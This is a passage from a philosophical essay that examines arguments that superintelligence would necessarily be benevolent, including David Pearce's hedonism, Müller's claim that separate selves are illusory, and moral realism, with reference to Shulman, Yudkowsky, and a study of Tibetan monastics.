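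Even among creatures that feel, the argument from hedonism does not show that greater intelligence would lead to universal happiness, as Pearce's own example of Genghis Khan illustrates. If we made Khan more intelligent and changed nothing else, we should expect him to be happier and to conquer more cities. Pearce relies on impartial understanding to get from one's own happiness to everyone's. This again assumes that understanding leads to caring, and the argument from hedonism does not support that assumption.

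His 2025 *Social Media Unsorted Postings* make a more modest argument. He says most humans are callous but not malicious, and are even weakly benevolent when it requires no sacrifice. If AI and biotechnology made it easy to end the suffering of wild animals, people probably wouldn't vote to keep it. Someone unwilling to give up meat for the sake of a pig might well buy meat grown without the pig if it tasted the same and cost no more. As a forecast about humans, this is more persuasive than the appeal to perfect empathy. But it applies only to agents that already care a little, and the two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would care at all.

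### Why it wouldn't just stimulate itself

An intelligent agent that wanted only to feel good might become a "wirehead", someone who gets pleasure by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly, for example with an electrode, and loses interest in everything else. A superintelligent wirehead could be perfectly happy without reducing anyone else's suffering.

Pearce expects selection to eliminate such agents. He says humans who discover heroin or electrodes aren't motivated to raise children, so other people outbreed them. Similarly, he expects minds that settle empty parts of the galaxy to outnumber those that stay at home in a stupor. He notes that this seems to threaten his own prediction, since selection would then work against any very happy being. He replies that selection acts against agents that ignore what happens around them, whereas an agent living on gradients of bliss would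 still notice and respond.

Selection would eliminate idle superintelligences without favouring compassionate ones. By Pearce's own account, selection produced jealousy, predation and the hedonic treadmill. A civilisation that spent half its resources relieving strangers' pain could lose ground to one that spent everything on expansion. Selection also requires rivals, and Pearce grants that a self-limiting superintelligence "might be credible" if there were only one and it discovered how to stimulate itself.

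### Who would do it, and who would be left

Pearce does not expect ChatGPT's successors to abolish suffering by coming to understand it, because he thinks digital computers will never feel anything. His 2024 slides outline a full-spectrum superintelligence that combines unfeeling digital AI, neurochips and genetically rewritten biological minds. These minds would be our descendants, or perhaps some of us after extensive genetic editing.

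In 2012 Pearce thought that enhancement through the germline, the genes that parents pass on, would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. By July 2026 he was writing that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could bring a civilisation of superintelligence, long life and "superhappiness" within reach later this century. He is still gloomy about politics and war, and thinks the end of the old order may be "ugly and prolonged".

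In the meantime, he says, digital AI could advise prospective parents on genes and watch over every cubic metre of the living world. He planned a talk in London in May 2025 on what we should do if there are other planets full of suffering animals. He leans towards thinking there are none nearby, but says that if there are, only digital AI could conceivably travel there to help. In the same *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, he warns that people who deny that computers can suffer, himself included, had better make sure they aren't committing a moral catastrophe.

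Pearce also responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He had not yet read the book, but he doubted that a machine ignorant of all conscious experience could threaten life as a whole, though he said he didn't want to play down the other risks. His reassurance about digital AI depends on doubts about how capable it can become, not on a claim that it would be kind, so it won't reassure someone who thinks an unfeeling machine could be supremely capable.

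Pearce does not expect the superintelligence he predicts to preserve humans as they are. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth, and he compares the end of "archaic humans" to the way small children disappear by growing up. In his 2025 postings he writes that no full-spectrum superintelligence would choose to conserve "pain-ridden Darwinian malware", by which he means creatures like us. In the 2026 essay he also discusses cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. He thinks it debatable whether a superintelligence would consider it ethical to revive such people unaltered, since it would want them to be happy and might therefore want to change them.

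### Utilitronium

Ethical theories differ on what the world should look like once suffering has ended. Classical utilitarians want to maximize pleasure minus pain, while strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Pearce points out that negative utilitarians would have no duties left after the last pain ended, while classical utilitarians would still have most of their work left, because they would want to create as much pleasure as possible.

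If bliss in a million years counts as much as bliss today, and the only aim is to maximize it, then any matter not producing bliss is wasted. A classical utilitarian therefore seems committed to turning all accessible matter into utilitronium, matter arranged to produce as much bliss as possible. Pearce imagines this as a "utilitronium shockwave" spreading across the cosmos. Uniform bliss leaves nothing to think about or act on, so the shockwave would also end intelligent life. Unlike a wirehead, who leaves others alone, it would convert everyone it reached.

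People usually consider negative utilitarianism more dangerous than classical utilitarianism. It is hard to see why a strict negative utilitarian shouldn't press a button that painlessly ends all life. Pearce takes this danger seriously. He says that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and he imagines compassionate people with bioweapons. But he argues that once suffering is gone, only the classical utilitarian still has a reason to get rid of humanity.

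It is also unclear what a classical utilitarian superintelligence should build. The sublime experiences of a few planet-sized minds might or might not be worth more than any number of specks of mild pleasure. Pearce calls the best arrangement of matter "very much an open question", even for someone who accepts classical utilitarianism.

In 2026 Pearce described himself as a "button-pressing negative utilitarian" but said that, for technical reasons, he expects a blissful future. His 2025 postings allow that gradients of bliss may be only a transitional stage, and that later ages could come arbitrarily close to pure "hedonium", another word for utilitronium. The prediction that superintelligence would abolish suffering doesn't tell us which future to expect, because an empty universe, a living world of happy animals and a cosmos of uniform bliss would all contain no suffering.

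### Wanting something other than bliss

Many people say they want things besides pleasure, and psychological hedonists have to explain this away. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. Plenty of people say they would refuse to plug in for life because they want, for example, to write a novel, not just feel as though they had written one. A hedonist can reply that they refuse only because the thought of the tank is unpleasant. That may be true of some people, but if hedonists can explain every choice this way, their theory no longer predicts anything.

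In his 2013 exchange with Yudkowsky, Pearce noted that wanting and enjoying depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Drugs acting on the opioid system can produce bliss without desire, and boosting dopamine while blocking the opioid pathways can produce desire without pleasure. Pearce was discussing whether happiness has to motivate, but the finding is also some evidence against his expectation that superintelligence would end suffering. If a creature can desperately want what it does not enjoy, making it more intelligent will get it more of what it wants, which may not be happiness.

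Yudkowsky's disagreement was partly personal. He had read Pearce as a teenager and, by his own account, had been a follower who accepted a kind of duty to be as happy as possible. Later, as part of his wider theory of morality, he decided that the universe has no built-in scale that obliges him to want this, and he found that he didn't want to be super happy all the time. He agreed with Pearce that future beings should be very smart and pretty happy most of the time, but they disagreed about whether it was important to go further.

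Yudkowsky had already written a story about this, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the heart of goodness. The Superhappies, who are far more powerful, have abolished their own pain, and they are as horrified that humans let their children suffer as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They offer a settlement that would change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious, and humans would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles and take on some alien tastes. The story has two endings. In one, humanity accepts. In the other, which Yudkowsky labelled the true one, the crew blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from the other human worlds, killing everyone still living near it.

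The Superhappies are more or less what Pearce hopes for, and they are sincerely kind. The story gives no reason to doubt that such beings could exist, but it shows that we might have good reasons to refuse their help, even though they understand suffering and want to end it. In the 2013 thread, one commenter replied that the character who resists doesn't know what superhappiness is like, and would see the point once he had tried it. No doubt he would, but a man rewired to love paperclips would also be glad of it afterwards, so being glad afterwards can't show that the change was a good one.

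Pearce used to say that nobody would have to lose their values. In 2012 he wrote that we could keep as much of our "preference architecture" as we pleased, and go on preferring Mozart to Morrissey in "Seventh Heaven". In 2013 he told Yudkowsky that people could even keep the belief that some things matter more than happiness. By 2026 he had changed his mind. He now calls this reassurance, his pitch to conservative audiences, "just verbiage", and says that anyone who goes through the change will "become a different creature". He doesn't think this matters, though Yudkowsky's starship crew evidently did.

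### Has compassion grown with knowledge?

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that history shows some sign that understanding tends to bring compassion. In his account, people who have to justify their conduct to others in their group find that their reasons apply to outsiders too, so concern spreads from family and tribe to all humans and eventually to animals. Pearce draws on this idea but says that our circle of empathy expands "only slowly and fitfully".

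Animals are the difficult case for this expectation. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, mostly chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. That is about ten for every human alive. Many more people worry about animals than did a century ago, but human knowledge has also made it possible to raise and kill far more of them. Pearce conceded in 2013 that factory farming had kept growing even as concern for animals increased, and he put his hopes in meat grown from cells. If he is right, factory farming will end because of cheaper technology rather than greater understanding.

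The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the history is also selective. Earlier societies gave great moral weight to gods, ancestors and graves, which modern people mostly ignore. We don't count this as a loss of compassion, because we think the gods never existed and the dead don't mind. Even if we are right, part of what looks like moral progress is a change in which beings people believe in, and we tend to call such a change an expansion when it leads to our own views. This doesn't refute Pearce, who thinks ordinary human empathy is badly defective and expects better minds to do better, but it leaves him without much of a human trend to extrapolate from.

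### A superintelligence that would rather not know

Pearce's latest prediction is hard to reconcile with his original one. In 2012 he held that a superintelligence could not be ignorant of anyone's suffering. In July 2026 he tentatively predicted that superintelligences will choose "invincible super-ignorance" of suffering. He now thinks deeply understanding suffering would drive anyone insane. He says beings who live between +70 and +100 will have little wish to visit the +60s, let alone the depths their ancestors knew, and he hopes they will forget our world like a bad dream.

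He could reconcile the two claims by saying that superintelligence first understands suffering, then abolishes it, and only then forgets it. But it would have to understand suffering while suffering still exists, when on his new view that understanding would be unbearable. He says he doesn't want to understand cluster headaches, which are among the worst pains people report, empathically and just urgently wants to prevent them. This is a sensible attitude, and it is hard to see why a superintelligence couldn't share it. But if someone can want to prevent a pain without fully grasping what it is like, that wish must come from something other than full understanding.

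## The argument that separate selves are an illusion

Pearce and Müller both have to explain why a mind that cares about its own pain should care about anyone else's. They answer that the boundary between selves isn't real. If they are right, selfishness rests on a factual mistake that a superintelligence would not make.

### Three views of who you are

In *I Am You*, Daniel Kolak (2004) named three positions on personal identity. Closed individualism is the common-sense view that each of us is a separate person who stays the same person throughout life. Empty individualism is the view that no self lasts over time, so each moment of experience is its own subject. Open individualism is the view that everyone is one and the same subject of experience. Kolak defends open individualism, and finds variations on it in the Upanishads and in the writings of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger.

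In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit challenges the common-sense view of personal identity with cases in which one person divides into two. Suppose Anna's body is dying but her brain is healthy, and either half of it could carry her memories and character by itself. Surgeons transplant the left half into one body and the right half into another. Two women, Bea and Cleo, wake up. Each remembers Anna's childhood and is sure that she is Anna.

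A closed individualist can't say that Anna is both women, because Bea and Cleo are two people, and one may catch a cold while the other is well. Anna can't be just one of them either, because nothing makes Bea a better candidate than Cleo. The remaining answer is that Anna has died. But if only the left half had survived the operation, most of us would say that Anna had survived as Bea, and it is odd that she dies because the other half survived too.

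The case isn't a problem for an empty individualist, who holds that Anna at breakfast was already a different subject from Anna at lunch. Memory and character linked the two, and they now link Anna in the same way to both Bea and Cleo. Parfit concluded that these links, rather than identity, are what matter in survival. Kolak counts him as an empty individualist, along with the Buddha and Hume. An open individualist will say that Bea, Cleo, the surgeons and the reader are all Anna.

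Closed individualists can accept that Anna dies, so the case doesn't refute them, though it makes their view less obvious. The case also doesn't help us choose between the other two views. That choice matters here because open individualism implies that your pain is mine, so I have the same reason to prevent it as any other pain of mine, while empty individualism implies that even the pain I will feel tomorrow isn't mine.

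Müller writes "open/empty individualism", as if the difference between the two did not matter. Pearce appears to be an empty individualist. He allows that a self may be unified only for a moment, and in 2013 he complained that selfish people privilege "one particular here-and-now" over all others. He also writes of many subjects of experience, whereas open individualists believe there is only one.

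### Müller's superintelligence

In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Müller claims that an organism's earlier and later stages relate to it in the same way as any other organism in the universe does, so it has no logical basis for privileging its own viewpoint or satisfaction. He expects a superintelligence to find this obvious and therefore to take into account the preferences of every sentient being, including animals and possibly machines and aliens. Since these beings want such different things, he thinks the only values that apply to all of them are good and bad feelings, which he regards as objective value.

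Müller's claim about earlier and later stages is too strong. What I did yesterday affected my memories and body today in a way that what you did yesterday did not, and Parfit accepts these links. Müller could claim only that these links give me no reason to favour myself, but that is harder to establish.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, replied that he found the argument hard to understand. He offered a five-step reconstruction of it.

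1. Pleasure and pain are intrinsically motivating for brains or algorithms organized around them.
2. All the apparent differences in what people want reduce to different vehicles of pleasure or pain.
3. Anyone who reflects intelligently on their own desires will therefore arrive at egoistic hedonism, the pursuit of their own pleasure.
4. Our concept of personal identity is hard to square with physicalism, so intelligent beings will conclude that there is no ego and that egoism is untenable.
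5. Hedonism without the ego becomes total utilitarianism, the attempt to satisfy everyone's desires added together, all of which are desires about pleasure and pain.

Müller accepted this summary, except that he preferred "good and bad feelings" to "pleasure and pain", which he thought too narrow.

Shulman mainly attacked the claim that all desires reduce to pleasure and pain, since the later steps of the argument depend on it. People want things like equality or being remembered after they die, and Müller considered such desires errors unless they lead to good feelings. Shulman asked by what standard they were errors. He said one could equally claim that any activity that fails to maximize offspring is a mistake, because evolution built us to reproduce. Müller answered that feelings are the one thing we can be certain about. Shulman considered this an axiom that other philosophers don't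 accept. He added that programmers already write software that has preferences about a model of its environment but nothing resembling pleasure or pain. Müller might be right about what is valuable and still have no basis for predicting what a machine would do.

Shulman also noticed that Müller trusts direct experience when it presents pleasure as good, but not when it presents us as lasting through time. And each organism directly experiences only its own pleasure. Müller conceded part of this, suggesting that an organism might be 100 per cent certain of its own feelings and only 95 per cent certain that others have any, and so might put 5 per cent more value on its own. An agent that applied this small discount would still be far kinder than most people. But direct experience makes each of us certain only of what we feel now, so Müller needs the claim that the self is unreal to give everyone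 else's feelings the same authority.

### The burger and the cow

Pearce makes the argument with an example from *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), a LessWrong guide to rational choice. Jane must choose between a hamburger, which almost any cook can make edible, and monkfish, which will be superb or terrible depending on a chef she knows nothing about. The guide lists the possible outcomes for Jane, and Pearce asked how her choice would affect the cow.

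The cow's wish is much stronger than Jane's, and Pearce added that a veggieburger would please Jane almost as much. If she is scientifically literate, she will adopt what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the view from nowhere, a description of the world that favours no position in it. She will see that the cow's experience is as real as hers and order something else. Pearce compared building a bias towards one's own preferences into decision theory to putting the Earth at the centre of physics. He said the argument did not depend on moral realism.

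Yudkowsky replied that Jane has no false belief about being special. She correctly predicts what each choice will lead to, and picks the one that leads to the most burgers eaten by Jane. Pearce answered that she does not model the world accurately, because doing so would involve "grasping and impartially weighing" every first-person perspective in it. But grasping a perspective is different from weighing it. A bookmaker may know exactly how badly each team's supporters want their team to win, and may need to know it to set good odds, without giving those wishes any weight in deciding what to do. Jane could likewise grasp the cow's preference without weighing it.

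A commenter made the same point with "cow-satan", a being who has studied slaughter for centuries, has virtually experienced it himself, and gives the cow's preference zero weight. Pearce said that no such being could exist, because the description contains a hidden contradiction. He would win the argument if he could show the contradiction, but he said only that he expected a mind that fully represented the cow's terror not to discount it, which was the point in dispute.

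Another commenter, IlyaShpitser, said that if he chose to privilege his own preferences, he was not irrational but "at most possibly being a bastard". Pearce asked him whether a man who steals from his own pension fund is also a bastard, or irrational. Most people would call the man a fool, so this raises the same problem as Jane's hangover.

### Being at the centre

Pearce thinks Jane's choice seems reasonable to her because each of us experiences a world centred on one body, and natural selection favoured ancestors who gave that centre priority. He calls the result an illusion that is useful to our genes. Our own child seems inherently more important than a faraway country, and he thinks someone might well sacrifice a small country to keep the child.

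A commenter whom Pearce addressed as Tim objected to the word "illusion". He said that a robot is also at the centre of its world, because that is where its sensors are. We really are at the centre of our own perspectives, and a camera's picture is limited without being illusory. Another commenter distinguished being at the centre of one's own view from thinking oneself more important, since even the most altruistic person sees everything from where they are standing.

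Pearce granted that few people believe they are the centre of the universe, and that the idea is absurd when stated. He said the bias is implicit and shows in our behaviour, because we treat beings in other times and places as if their existence were second-rate.

He may be right about many people. Someone who has never thought about what happens in an abattoir probably understands it poorly, and understanding it better might put them off burgers. But Tim pointed out that egoists don't deny that others have minds. They just care more about themselves. If Jane believed that her pleasure mattered more from every point of view, she would hold a belief without evidence, and learning physics or philosophy might correct it. If she simply wants her dinner, she has no such belief to correct. Similarly, a mother can pay for her own son's schooling and nobody else's without thinking that he matters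 more than other boys from every point of view.

Readers of Müller's essay had the same disagreement. One agreed that an organism has no logical basis for privileging its own viewpoint, but added that it has none for not privileging it either. Another replied that he was not objectively more important than other people, and so should not believe that he was. He expected the answer that preferences, unlike beliefs, can be completely arbitrary, and complained that this answer assumes the orthogonality thesis. It does come close to assuming it, but Müller and Pearce are trying to show that the thesis is false, so they need an argument that evidence constrains preferences as it does beliefs, and the unreality of the self doesn't provide one.

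### What is left without the self

If Pearce is right about the self, Jane can no longer justify looking after tomorrow's Jane and ignoring the cow on the grounds that tomorrow's Jane will be her, because on empty individualism both are other subjects. Pearce wants her to conclude that she should care about the cow as she cares about tomorrow's Jane. But she could just as consistently conclude that she has no special reason to care about either, and have another drink tonight without worrying about tomorrow's hangover. Parfit considered the view that, without a lasting self, we have no reason for special concern about our own futures, and he didn't think he could rule it out.

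Khafra, another commenter, argued that if we shrink the self to a moment, a man who robs his own pension is a bastard, because he is robbing someone else, whereas if we enlarge it to include all sentient beings, a man who robs other people's pensions is merely stupid. Khafra defended the ordinary, person-sized self on the practical grounds that persons can make enforceable contracts, and agents that can do this outcompete agents that can't.

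Pearce replied that slave-owners could have used similar practical reasoning to ignore the preferences of slaves. He was right that winning a competition doesn't make a standard correct. But khafra had also asked what mechanism would make every sufficiently capable agent adopt the preferences of weaker ones, and could see none. Pearce agreed that how an ideally rational agent should act is a separate question from what could turn us into such agents. Khafra's question matters more for predicting what a superintelligence will do.

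Open individualism avoids the difficulty with tomorrow's Jane, because if there is only one subject, ordinary self-interest already covers the cow. Herrán (2021), in *Empty, Open and Closed Individualism*, argues that empty and open individualism both support altruism by expanding what counts as self-interest. For this argument to move Jane, she must accept that she is a cow whose pain she will never feel as Jane, and care about that pain as she does about pains she feels. Even if she accepts the metaphysics, she may not care. She must also already be self-interested, or there is no self-interest to expand.

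### An agent with no ego

The paperclip maximizer's goal is that paperclips exist, whoever makes them. It is not an egoist, and would scrap itself if that led to more paperclips. If we convinced it that it was a different subject from one moment to the next, or that it and all of humanity were one subject, it would go on as before, because its goal does not refer to a self.

One commenter tried to widen Pearce's argument to cover this case. He said that a rational machine must care about objectivity, and that nothing is objectively special about the machine or about paperclips. Someone replied that the machine simply wants paperclips, without believing they are special. Like Jane, it has no belief about importance that an argument could correct.

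In his exchange with Shulman, Müller said that machines without feelings would have to infer that feelings exist by observing living things. He supposed that, without real values, these machines would have no logical reason to act one way or another. However, a chess program chooses moves without having feelings.

Even an agent with a goal about itself does not need a theory of the self. A machine that works to keep its own battery charged could identify the battery by its serial number. If someone copied the machine, as the surgeons in effect copied Anna, it would need a rule about which battery counted, but that rule would not have to include everyone's batteries.

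So the argument that separate selves are an illusion applies only to minds that feel and put themselves first. Humans are such minds, and we can test whether people who reject the idea of a self become less selfish.

### Do people who deny the self give more?

Tibetan Buddhism teaches monks and nuns that there is no lasting self and that belief in one feeds egoism and the fear of death. In *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) credit the Indian philosopher Śāntideva with the prediction that someone who understands that there is no self should fear death less and care more for others. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction by giving questionnaires to monastics at Tibetan monasteries in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi,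 and Americans recruited over the internet.

Researchers asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, and whether they had a core self that never changes. A group of 1,585 rated how much they feared the loss of the self in death.

To measure generosity, Nichols and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had six months to live and that a medicine would give them six more. There was only one dose, and if they declined it, it would go to a stranger with the same illness. They made this choice ten times, with the stranger's gain ranging from a month or less to more than five years. The researchers gave this task to 701 Americans, 240 Hindus and 240 monastics.

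| Group | Connectedness to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self in death (1–7) | Kept the medicine in all ten choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (non-religious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (non-religious) |

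The monastics accepted the doctrine. Every one rated their connectedness to themselves five years ahead as zero, and 95 per cent said that the absence of a lasting self was a reason not to fear death. Yet they feared the loss of the self far more than any other group, and most would not give up six months of their own life even to extend a stranger's by more than five years.

The choices were imaginary, and Nichols and colleagues allow that the monastics may have been more honest than the other groups, though they had no good reason to think so, or may have thought their own lives more useful than a stranger's. They also studied only one Buddhist tradition. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols, however, found in 2013 that beliefs about whether the self persists affect charitable giving. The summary of the University of Oxford's *2015 Welcome & Loebel Lecture in Neuroethics* also mentions experiments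 in which changing people's beliefs about the persistence of the self affected their generosity. So denying the self may well affect how people treat others, but a lifetime among Buddhist teachings doesn't reliably make them generous.

Nichols and colleagues favour the explanation that the monastics still feel like lasting selves. Someone who remembers a first kiss will feel that it happened to them, whatever they believe about personal identity. Even the Tibetan sage Milarepa, in his autobiography, describes his overwhelming grief at finding his mother's bones as though he were still the man who found them. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a mistaken theory of the self, which good arguments can remove, from the innate habit of clinging to a self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators. Garfield and colleagues conclude that, for someone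 who wants to become less egoistic, "a little Buddhism may be worse than none at all".

Pearce could say that a superintelligence would be like an experienced meditator, who has lost the habit of thinking as a separate self as well as the belief in one. Experienced meditators might give away the medicine, but Nichols and colleagues left that question for future research. If meditation is needed to make a mind generous, then knowing the truth about the self is not enough, and generosity depends on the kind of training a mind has had.

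Some 2025 proposals for improving the behaviour of AI systems involve training of roughly this kind. Their proponents want to give the systems a non-dual outlook, in which the division between self and other is not fundamental. They assume that developers would have to instil this outlook, and do not rely on a system reaching it by becoming more intelligent.

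## The argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truth

Moral realists argue that if some acts really are wrong, a mind far better than ours at finding things out should discover which ones and then avoid them. This argument has four premises and needs no theory of consciousness or of the self.

1. There are moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. Greater intelligence finds them.
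3. Believing them moves the agent who believes them.
4. That motive is strong enough to defeat the agent's other goals.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence that began with the goal of making paperclips would give it up once it recognised the harm this caused. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) attributes an argument of this kind to Olle Häggström, who combined moral realism with the claims that we can know moral truths and that moral judgements motivate. The third and fourth premises are about motivation, which raises separate problems. The first two are about whether moral truths exist and whether a superintelligence would discover them.

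### Whether there are moral truths

*Morality is Objective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for moral realism with the example of somebody hitting a baby with a hammer. An anti-realist must say that "this is wrong" is false, neither true nor false, or true only because of somebody's opinion. The essay rejects all three as unbelievable. The view that moral sentences are neither true nor false also faces a grammatical problem. If "murder is wrong" were a sort of command, asking whether murder is wrong would make no more sense than asking "whether shut the door".

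The essayist also argues from desires that seem foolish. Suppose a man wants to eat a car, though he knows it will hurt and he won't enjoy any of it. If all reasons come from what we want, he has a reason to eat it and we can't call him irrational, though most of us would. The essayist concludes that some reasons don't depend on anyone's desires, and that moral reasons are among them.

An anti-realist can answer that a real man who wanted to eat a car would also want to keep his teeth, so eating it would be foolish by his own standards. This answer fails if we imagine that eating the car is all he wants. But even if such a man is irrational, the example only concerns what is bad for him and doesn't show that he has a reason to care about the car's owner.

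Another objection to moral facts is that they would be too strange, since nobody can weigh or photograph one. The essayist replies that we already accept facts like this. For example, married bachelors were impossible even before there was a physical universe. Believing in square circles because you find them cool is unreasonable, and that is a fact about what people ought to believe. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the essay, said that we ought to follow the evidence only if we want accurate beliefs. He compared this to chess, whose rules don't show that there is one true game.

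The philosopher Richard Y Chappell replied with an old puzzle about emeralds. Every emerald anyone has seen is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, say 2050, and blue otherwise. We expect emeralds dug up in 2051 to be green, and Chappell thinks this is more reasonable than expecting them to be blue, whatever our goals. If he is right, there is at least one objective norm that can't be physically observed. This is a good reply to people who reject moral facts only because they are odd, but it leaves open whether there are norms for desires as well as for beliefs.

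Most philosophers side with the realists. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62 per cent of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*; the survey is described in Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Dung reports that the figures among specialists in metaethics are 65 per cent and 26 per cent.

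The blog post *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* uses expert opinion to criticise the forum's members, most of whom reject realism with great confidence. The criticism seems fair, but the 62 per cent may not all believe the same thing. Another post, *I think there’s enormous variation in what people mean by “moral realism”*, calls the term "mostly useless" for that reason. It expresses confidence that philosophers read the survey question in different ways, but doubt that their readings were radically different.

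On a more detailed question in the survey, 32 per cent of 1,024 philosophers favoured naturalist realism, which makes moral facts part of the natural world, and 27 per cent favoured non-naturalist realism, which doesn't. If the naturalists are right, a superintelligence might learn what is good by studying people and animals, much as it would learn medicine, whereas if the non-naturalists are right, it would need something more like mathematical insight. A further 21 per cent chose constructivism, which holds that moral truths come from the standpoint or reasoning of agents. On that view, it is less clear what a machine that didn't share our standpoint would find.

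In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives moral realism better odds than the survey does, at 85 per cent. He then argues that we lose nothing by assuming realism is true, because if it is false, nothing matters and it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. He gives this wager even odds of being right, which leaves a 7.5 per cent chance that realism is false and the wager fails. He concludes that there is "a 92.5% chance that moral realism is true".

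The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a wager can give us a reason to act as if something is true without making it more likely to be true. Insuring a house because a fire would ruin the owner doesn't make a fire more likely. The probability of realism is still 85 per cent, and a machine can discover moral truths only if there are some. A LessWrong commenter also objected that the wager rests on a misunderstanding of realism, which is a claim about whether moral statements state facts. A mother who thinks there are no such facts can still care very much whether her children live.

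### Müller's argument from certainty

Most realists rest their first principles on intuition. In *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, Müller wanted something more certain and thought he had found it in feelings. His example in the discussion is a man who enjoys kissing a woman. The man might be living in a simulation, the woman might be computer data, and all of physics might be false in the universe that runs the simulation, but he can't be wrong that the kiss felt good.

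Müller concludes that the goodness of good feelings is "a datum of highest certainty about the world", while everything we believe about objects is inferred. He also thinks this closes the is–ought gap. He says that ethics defines the good as what ought to be, and that good feelings are facts we directly perceive as good, so they are both "is" and "ought". On this view, a superintelligence looking for the most secure starting point in ethics would begin with the goodness of good feelings.

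"Good" has two meanings in this argument. The man is certain that the kiss was pleasant, but he isn't certain in the same way that the world ought to contain more such pleasure, or that strangers have a reason to bring it about. He might enjoy the kiss enormously and still wonder whether it was a good thing, because the woman is married to his brother. Müller could reply that the feeling is good and only its consequences are bad, which may be true, but the man doesn't learn that by feeling it.

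Müller also needs to show that only feelings are good in themselves, and someone could be certain that pleasure is good without being certain of that. Shulman asked about other things we feel directly, such as anger and a sense of fairness. Müller answered that anger is about the outside world and may be mistaken about it. Shulman replied that people also feel approval when they merely imagine an equal society.

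Müller challenged Yudkowsky, or anyone else, to defend a value that doesn't reduce to good and bad feelings. One commenter replied that he wanted to know more about the future, even though he expected to make little use of the knowledge and to get only a tiny good feeling from it. He was sure no argument would make him give up this wish.

Many philosophers seem to value something besides how their lives feel. In the PhilPapers survey, 77 per cent said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. Müller's explanation was that people refuse because a life in the machine would stop them from helping others to feel good and would give them only a narrow range of pleasures. This may explain some refusals, but hardly those of people who refuse because they want to write a real novel.

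None of this proves Müller wrong about what is valuable. But Shulman, who regarded Müller's view as an axiom that other philosophers don't accept, asked how a better working memory or faster thought would settle who is right, and Müller never really answered.

### Whether intelligence would find them

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, also by a realist, gives the simplest case for the second premise. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs about reality, and if there are moral facts, they are part of reality, so intelligent agents will tend to have true beliefs about them too. On this view, it would be odd to expect a superintelligence to master geology, tax law and Finnish but not ethics.

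History may offer some support for this argument. Dung, summarizing his paper for a philosophy newsletter, gives the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as the most striking exception. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, were worse exceptions, since they supported Hitler early and enthusiastically. The Nazis also drove many of the best German scientists out of the country for being Jewish, and those scientists didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose them.

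The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, has better evidence. Psychopaths have cognitive as well as moral deficits, which suggests to Railton that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If they do, a machine might be unable to develop general intelligence without some moral ability. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. Evidence about human brains also may not apply to machines that learn in other ways.

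Bentham's Bulldog argues mainly by comparison with mathematics. He says a machine that took over the world would have to know calculus and would know that there can't be married bachelors. It couldn't learn these things just by looking, because they aren't facts about physical objects. If it can discover mathematical and modal facts (facts about what is possible or necessary), he sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral facts.

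Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes the same comparison more cautiously. A correct proof is correct whether a human, a machine or an extraterrestrial finds it, so all three will reach the same result. If moral truths are real in this way, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them, but not a certainty, because it is an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them.

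#### Rival axioms

A proof shows that a theorem follows from some axioms, but it can't show that the axioms are right, and mathematicians sometimes have a choice of axioms. The continuum hypothesis, for example, is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor disprove it. A superintelligence could add the hypothesis or its denial to the axioms and work out the consequences of each much faster than we can, but it still wouldn't know which to believe. In the PhilPapers survey, only 38 per cent of the 478 philosophers who answered thought that the hypothesis is definitely true or false.

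Logic alone may be unable to settle many ethical disputes. Suppose Priya thinks that only feelings matter, and Tom thinks that a promise to a dying man binds you even if breaking it would make everyone happier. Through argument, Priya will learn what her view commits her to, and Tom may find a contradiction in his. Once both have made their views consistent, they may still disagree, with no logical errors left to correct.

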